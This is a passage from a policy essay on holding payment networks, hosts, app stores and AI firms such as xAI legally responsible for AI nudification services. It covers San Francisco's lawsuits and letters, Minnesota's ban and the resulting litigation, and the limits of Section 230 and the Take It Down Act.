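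In August 2025, the 47 attorneys general also wrote to payment companies, including Visa, Mastercard, PayPal, Apple Pay and Google Pay. They asked the companies to identify sellers of deepfake NCII and of the tools for making it, and to stop processing those sellers' payments. The letters gave the companies notice of the trade, though not of every seller in it. In July 2026, San Francisco told Apple and Google by letter that they had known for almost a year about their role in processing these payments, according to InternetUA's *Apple та Google мають видаляти додатки для оголення зображень людей* (2026).

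A card network usually has no direct contract with the seller. A bank or payment firm signs up the merchant, and the network sets the rules that both must follow. Some nudify sites take advantage of this arrangement by using cryptocurrency checkouts, and a network cannot be indifferent to a merchant it cannot recognise. But it could buy credits on the busiest sites with a test card, see which account received the money and tell the responsible bank to close it. If the network received a list of sites and did not even try this, Franks would have a good case against it.

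Payment companies may also lack protection even without her amendment, because subsection (c)(1) protects publishing, and taking a payment does not look much like publishing. In a group of lawsuits that tested this, players sued Apple, Google and Facebook over casino apps that imitate slot machines and sell virtual chips that nobody can cash in. In 2022 Judge Edward Davila, a federal trial judge in California, held that Section 230 barred claims over the platforms' hosting and promotion of the apps, but not the claim that they had processed illegal gambling payments, because that claim did not depend on anything the platforms had published. In September 2025 he again let most of the payment claims continue, but allowed the companies to appeal immediately.

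If other courts accept this reasoning, Section 230 probably protects Apple when its store lists the app, which is something like publishing, but may not protect it when it takes part in a sale by charging Tom for credits and keeping a commission. Franks wanted the Wisconsin court to draw this line in *Armslist*. Davila found it in existing law, though a trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts.

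Losing the defence may not matter much if no law makes it wrongful to process the payments. In *Perfect 10 v. Visa* (2007), a company that sold nude photographs had repeatedly told Visa which websites were selling stolen copies, and Visa kept processing those sites' payments. The Ninth Circuit still ruled for Visa, because the payments made the copying more profitable but did not help anyone copy or distribute the pictures. Visa could make the same argument about nudify credits, because the software makes the image and Visa only processes the payment.

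*Fleites v. MindGeek* initially went differently. Serena Fleites sued the owner of Pornhub over a sexual video of her at 13, and she sued Visa for processing the company's payments. In July 2022 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss her claim that Visa had joined a conspiracy, reasoning that Visa had allegedly known what MindGeek was doing and continued to give it the means to profit. The judge was ruling only on allegations. The claim also rested on federal sex-trafficking law, for which Congress had already made an exception to Section 230, so the ruling offers little guidance on how Section 230 would apply to a fake nude of an adult. But it does show how a judge might reason about a payment company that knows what a client is doing and does nothing about it.

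The main objection to pressuring these companies is that they tend to cut off far more than the unlawful material. In July 2025, after an Australian campaign group complained to payment companies about games depicting rape and incest, the game store Steam banned content that might break the payment companies' rules and removed many adult titles. Itch.io, a smaller store popular with independent developers, hid all its adult works from search while it reviewed them, including lawful work unrelated to the complaint. Mastercard said it had not demanded restrictions on games. Valve, which runs Steam, replied that the pressure had come through intermediaries that cited a Mastercard rule about damage to Mastercard's brand. The developers lost sales, and no company accepted responsibility for the restrictions.

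Franks could fairly answer that all this happened while Section 230 was fully in force. The companies were worried about their reputation and contracts, not a lawsuit from a victim, so the immunity did not protect those games. Her test, at least in the 2021 version, is also narrower than a rule about brand damage because it begins with unlawful conduct, and a drawing of an invented character does not depict a real person, as a fake nude of Anna does.

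But the case also shows how easily these companies can be pushed to withdraw service. A card network earns a tiny fee on each sale and would rather lose a small category of customers than examine it closely. If it could also be sued, it might drop every AI image editor that permits nudity, including those that artists use to draw people who do not exist. A court could reduce that danger by treating a targeted response as reasonable, so that a network could avoid liability by closing the accounts of documented nudify services while still serving lawful adult businesses. Franks's draft does not specify this, and a compliance department worried about lawsuits would want it written into the law.

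### Hosting providers

Hosts are the hardest of the five kinds of intermediary to cover with a single rule, because the word includes companies with very different powers. Some rent out the server that stores a nudify site and can take the site offline. Cloudflare, which serves many nudify sites, often relays traffic between visitors and someone else's server, speeding up the site and protecting it from attack. If Cloudflare withdraws, the site may become slower and more vulnerable to attack, but its files stay on that server.

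Neither kind of company normally inspects what its customers put online, so Franks's test would usually begin with a complaint. Such a complaint is easier to assess than the post about the dentist, since many of these sites advertise undressing on their front page. The provider could ask the customer for an explanation and end the contract if it didn't get a convincing one. A company that only delivers pages might reasonably pass the first complaint to the actual host, but not keep doing so after the host had ignored several.

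Cutting off service can shut a site down. MrDeepFakes, a website for sharing fake pornography that Franks called "notorious" in her 2024 statement, closed in May 2025 with a notice that a critical service provider had permanently withdrawn and that it had lost data. The site depended on a large archive and a community of users, both difficult to rebuild. A nudify service is easier to restore, because its operator can copy the software to a new provider and register another address within a day. A host that acts on every complaint may still find the same operator back under a different name. The host's protection would then depend on whether it had tried to recognise him.

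## What have lawsuits and new laws achieved, and how do they fit her position?

Lawsuits and official warnings have shut down some nudify sites and led to the removal of some apps, but no American court appears to have held an intermediary liable for helping a nudify service. Franks's comments in this area concern federal legislation and Grok, so any comparison with what San Francisco and Minnesota have done has to rest on her general position.

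### San Francisco sues the operators

David Chiu, San Francisco's elected city attorney, began by suing the owners of 16 of the most popular nudify sites in August 2024. Some of his senior litigators, who have teenage daughters, had texted him an article about girls targeted with AI-made pornography, he told Mantzarlis (2026) in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*. The sites had drawn more than 200 million visits in six months, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney sues most-visited websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2024). One site advertised itself as a way to get a woman's nudes without wasting time on dates.

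Chiu alleged violations of state and federal laws on deepfake pornography, revenge pornography and child pornography. He combined these allegations under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful business practices. A company that breaks another law in the course of its business can also violate this one, and a city attorney can then ask a court to stop the business and impose civil penalties.

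This approach avoids a problem that might stop Anna from suing. Chiu's deputy, Yvonne Meré, pointed out that the images carry no marks linking them to a particular website, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney's lawsuit* (2024). Anna could prove that somebody had made a fake nude from her photograph and still not know which service to sue. The city can instead base its case on what each site offers all its visitors.

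Suing the operators also avoids most of the dispute over Section 230. Their software adds the nudity, so they are probably information content providers for the resulting images, as Franks argues about Grok. The outcomes so far do not test that reading, because settlements set no precedent and defendants who never appeared in court raised no defence.

The first settlement came in mid-2025. Briver LLC, which had allegedly run two of the sites, agreed to pay $100,000 and accepted a permanent ban on operating such websites, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025). The city had amended its complaint that March to add more sites and name owners it could not identify at first. By February 2026 it had served eight defendants and settled with two of them, Briver and Richard Tang. Chiu expected default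 judgments, which a court can grant when a defendant does not respond, against at least three companies. His office was still trying to serve another defendant, Gaofan Xu.

Ten sites had gone offline or become inaccessible in California by June 2025. Eight months later the total was 11, and Chiu told Mantzarlis that they were shut "at least in California". A site that blocks Californians can still serve people elsewhere. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue later surveyed 181 sites, so even 11 complete closures would have removed only a small part of the market.

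Only one of the defendants was in the United States, according to the Daily Journal's *SF City Attorney files lawsuit against deepfake nude image generators* (2024). Fortune (2024) listed Estonia, Serbia and the United Kingdom among the sites' locations. A California judge can order an Estonian company to pay a penalty, but collecting it is harder.

Some of the closures depended on companies that Chiu had not sued. Certain domain registrars and registries, which sell and administer website addresses, helped his office take sites down. This supports Franks's practical point that a company several steps away from the abuser may be best able to stop him. It also shows that some intermediaries will act when a public official asks, without a court first finding them liable.

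A private suit against ClothOff, another nudify service, has run into the same difficulty of finding someone to sue. A New Jersey teenager sued its operator in October 2025 with free help from a Yale Law School clinic, alleging that a classmate had used ClothOff to digitally undress her in a photograph. The company is registered in the British Virgin Islands, and her lawyers believe that people in Belarus run it.

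### The letters to Apple and Google

In July 2026 Chiu sent Apple and Google letters naming 13 apps, eight in Apple's store and five in Google's, and gave the companies 28 days to remove them and cut ties with the developers. The apps mainly advertised face-swapping, but city investigators found that they could also put a person's face on an explicit image or generate fake nudity, according to TechSpot.

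Malwarebytes' *AI nudify apps spark legal scrutiny of Apple and Google’s profits* (2026) explains that Chiu is trying to get around Section 230 by focusing on how the stores handle in-app purchases and take a share of the money. This follows the distinction Judge Davila drew in the casino cases. But Chiu also accused the companies of aiding the sale of illegal images by hosting the apps, and Section 230 is more likely to block that part of his case.

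Chiu can also use Assembly Bill 621, a 2025 California statute that extends liability to those who knowingly facilitate, or recklessly aid or abet, the creation or distribution of sexually explicit deepfakes. InternetUA reports that victims can bring civil suits against intermediaries under it. In *Perfect 10*, Visa won partly because processing payments for stolen pictures did not count as helping anyone copy them. California's wording gives Chiu a better argument that processing payments is a form of help, although a court would still have to agree.

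The statute also changes the stores' incentives. If a user spends $10 on credits inside an app and the store keeps 30 percent, the store earns $3. Malwarebytes says civil penalties could reach $25,000 per violation. If each sale counted as a violation, a maximum penalty would equal the commission on more than 8,000 such purchases. That risk would give stores a financial incentive to check what they sell, an incentive that Franks says Section 230 has removed.

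California's standard resembles Franks's test of deliberate indifference, since both depend on what a company knew or chose to ignore. But California has created a liability without being able to remove a federal defence, so a court could find that Apple had recklessly helped a nudify service and still have to dismiss a claim about listing the app. Franks's amendment would remove that defence without making any new conduct illegal. If it were in force, Chiu would not need to rely so heavily on payments.

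Apple and Google removed at least eight of the 13 apps within days of the letters. Apple told Engadget (*Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*) that it had removed three, was terminating their developers' accounts and had contacted four more developers about violations. Google removed all five that Chiu had named. Malwarebytes wrote that ten of the 13 were still available, but it had subtracted only Apple's removals.

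The 28 days ran out in mid-August, and by early December there was no public sign that San Francisco had sued either company. Sherman, whose organisation had asked attorneys general in May to take legal action against the app stores, was still calling for it on 3 December. The removals may have satisfied Chiu, or he may still be preparing a case, but no court has ruled on his theory.

In *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts*, Tsai (2026) is unimpressed by Apple's October rule change. He points out that Apple had acknowledged these apps were already against its rules, and stricter wording does not help a reviewer catch an app that changes after approval. He also quotes WIRED's investigation of the disguised apps, which found that customers could pay through Apple Pay and Google Pay. Chiu could use that finding to show that the payment problem went beyond his 13 apps,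 but he would still have to prove that the companies knew about the disguised apps or were reckless in missing them.

### Minnesota's ban

Minnesota banned the technology itself. Since 1 August 2026, anyone who "owns or controls" a website, app or other service has been forbidden to let users access, download or use it to nudify a picture, according to the Minnesota Legislature's *New law bans access to nudification technology*. The law also bans advertising or promoting such a service. A person shown in an image can sue for up to three times her actual damages, and violators face a civil penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use.

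The ban covers realistic images of an identifiable person that show an "intimate part" not shown in the original picture. MPR News (2026) reported exceptions for cases that require technical or artistic skill, which should protect a painter but not a website that generates nude images of people with a click. The bill passed the House with one vote against and the Senate with none against.

Anna would not have to wait for Tom to share the picture, because allowing him to make it would already be illegal. Franks's 2021 draft depends on "unlawful" material or conduct. That would no longer be a weakness in Minnesota, because a hosting provider that ignored a complaint about a nudify service would be ignoring something clearly unlawful there.

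It is less clear which intermediaries the ban covers. Apple controls its store but not the apps in it, which their developers control. The advertising ban could apply to Meta when it runs an ad for a nudify app, though Meta would probably invoke Section 230 as a defense because someone else supplied the ad. A card company that only processes a payment neither controls nor promotes the service, so the law doesn't seem to cover it.

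xAI sued in late July, arguing that the law violates the First Amendment. Judge Donovan Frank refused to block it on 31 July and again on 4 September, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months and had not shown irreparable harm. He did not decide whether the law was likely to be constitutional, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI appealed, and on 2 October the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold while the case continues, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reported. Its order was a single sentence with no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). That appears to be where the case still stands.

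Critics who have no sympathy for xAI also think the law is badly drafted. On Techdirt, Mike Masnick objects that it applies even when the person in the picture has consented, and that its list of intimate parts includes the inner thigh. He quotes Kathryn Tewson, a legal commentator, who says Grok would break the law if she uploaded a picture of herself in a sundress and asked to see herself in a bikini. Masnick contrasts the new law with Minnesota's older law against sharing intimate images. The state's Supreme Court upheld the older law in 2020 because it required intent and a lack of consent, and made exceptions for speech such as journalism.

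The Minnesota Attorney General responds in the *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that the ban regulates what a tool can do, not what anyone says. The Attorney General also argues that xAI cannot speak for users who want to nudify people, since the company prohibits it. The first argument works well for a site that only undresses people, but it is weaker for a general image generator like Grok, because whether Grok has broken the law depends on what the finished picture shows.

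The critics are right that Minnesota could have written a narrower law. Tewson's bikini picture is not nonconsensual intimate imagery, because she agreed to it, and banning it doesn't help the people Franks campaigns for. But an exception for consent would need careful drafting, because a nudify site could add a box for users to tick claiming that the person in the picture had consented. The legislature could require the service to obtain consent directly from that person, which few of these sites would be able to do.

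The size of the penalty adds to the risk of overreach. A company that offers a general photo editor might disable every swimwear or medical edit to avoid penalties of up to $500,000 per use. Defenders of Section 230 predict similar excessive removal if companies lose immunity, but here a new prohibition would cause it.

### The suits against xAI

xAI is also defending itself against people whose images Grok altered. Five children have brought a class action in California, two Arkansas families have sued over pictures of their daughters, and a British MP has filed a claim of her own, according to the Minnesota Attorney General. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible losses from these and other claims. In late November the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX too.

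None of these suits appears to have produced a ruling on whether Section 230 protects xAI. The Minnesota case probably won't settle the question, because xAI's challenge relies on the First Amendment. But one of the state's arguments could hurt victims in other cases. Minnesota argues that Grok's image generator is not speech but a tool that helps users create content, and it cites *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software*, a 2019 Ninth Circuit case that a website won under Section 230.

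xAI could repeat that description in the other lawsuits. If users create the images and Grok is only a tool, the company can say that the content belongs to someone else. Franks's argument depends on the opposite view, that the prompt and the AI both contribute to the image. The two positions are not impossible to reconcile, since a company might have no message of its own to express and still help produce an unlawful picture. xAI has a similar difficulty. The more it claims the images as its own expression, the more it looks like an information content provider, so it is safer for the company to rely on its users' right to speak.

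### Criminal penalties and the Take It Down Act

Franks argues for a federal crime largely on the grounds that it would deter people and that suing is expensive. Testimony in Minnesota supports her point about cost. Megan Hurley, one of dozens of women whose pictures the same man had nudified, told legislators that she missed two months of work, spent her savings and went into debt while trying to recover and help find the other women.

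Deterrence is harder to establish. A sexual-violence organisation told the same legislature that more than half of victims do not know who targeted them. Tom may fear prison more than a lawsuit, but neither will worry him much if he expects to stay anonymous. In a criminal investigation, though, the police can try to identify him without Anna having to pay.

The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, made it a federal crime to knowingly publish nonconsensual intimate images, including realistic fakes. The penalty is up to two years in prison when the victim is an adult. Platforms that mainly carry users' content must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal rules.

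This helps Franks less against intermediaries than her argument about Section 230 might suggest. Section 230 is no defence to a federal prosecution, but prosecutors still need a defendant who committed the crime. Tom commits it if he posts the picture of Anna, but not if he only makes it. The app store that supplied the software and the company that processed his payment published nothing. Prosecutors could try to charge both companies with aiding Tom, but they would have to show that the companies intended to help him commit the crime, which is much harder than showing that they failed to check an app.

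The removal rules don't apply to most of these companies either. If Tom posts the picture on X, Anna can demand that X take it down. She can't use the same procedure to make Apple remove the app, because it covers images and not the tools that make them. The rules generally don't cover payment processors, advertising networks or ordinary search engines, because these don't mainly provide a forum for users' content. Some hosting providers may be covered, depending on the service they offer, but the law excludes companies that only provide internet access.

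Franks also objects to the Act's exception for a person who publishes an intimate image of himself or herself, which she says the sponsors never fixed. Read literally, the exception could protect a man who posts a sexual video of himself and his former partner without her consent. It might also protect a nudify user who adds himself to the image. A court could limit the exception to images in which nobody else appears, but Congress could have written that limit into the Act.

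Her organisation, CCRI, welcomed the new crime but criticised the removal rules, warning that people could misuse them against lawful material. That objection partly applies to her proposal, because a test of deliberate indifference would also give services a reason to act on complaints. But her test depends on whether the service responded reasonably, so a service could investigate a doubtful complaint and reject it. The removal rules allow less time to investigate because they set a 48-hour deadline.

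### The objection to punishment

The law professors Brenda Dvoskin and Thomas Kadri argue against making punishment the main response to this kind of abuse. A Spanish case shows why their objection matters for nudify services. In 2024 a juvenile court sentenced 15 schoolchildren to a year's probation over AI-made nudes of girls in their community. Fortune reported that the tool they had used was still online and still advertised as able to undress anyone. Other schoolchildren could therefore use it in the same way.

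Franks can reply that she never proposed relying on criminal law alone. The bill she backed in 2024 also included civil penalties, CCRI runs a helpline, and her amendments to Section 230 would expose companies to lawsuits without sending anyone to prison. Those amendments are a better answer to the Spanish case than her argument about deterrence, which is least convincing for teenagers who may not realise they are committing a crime.

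A policy focused on users would also suit the companies. According to MPR News, xAI has begun suing people it accuses of evading Grok's safeguards to make sexual images. Those users may well deserve to be sued, but under Franks's principle of collective responsibility, xAI would still share the blame, just as a bar would if a customer it served drove drunk.
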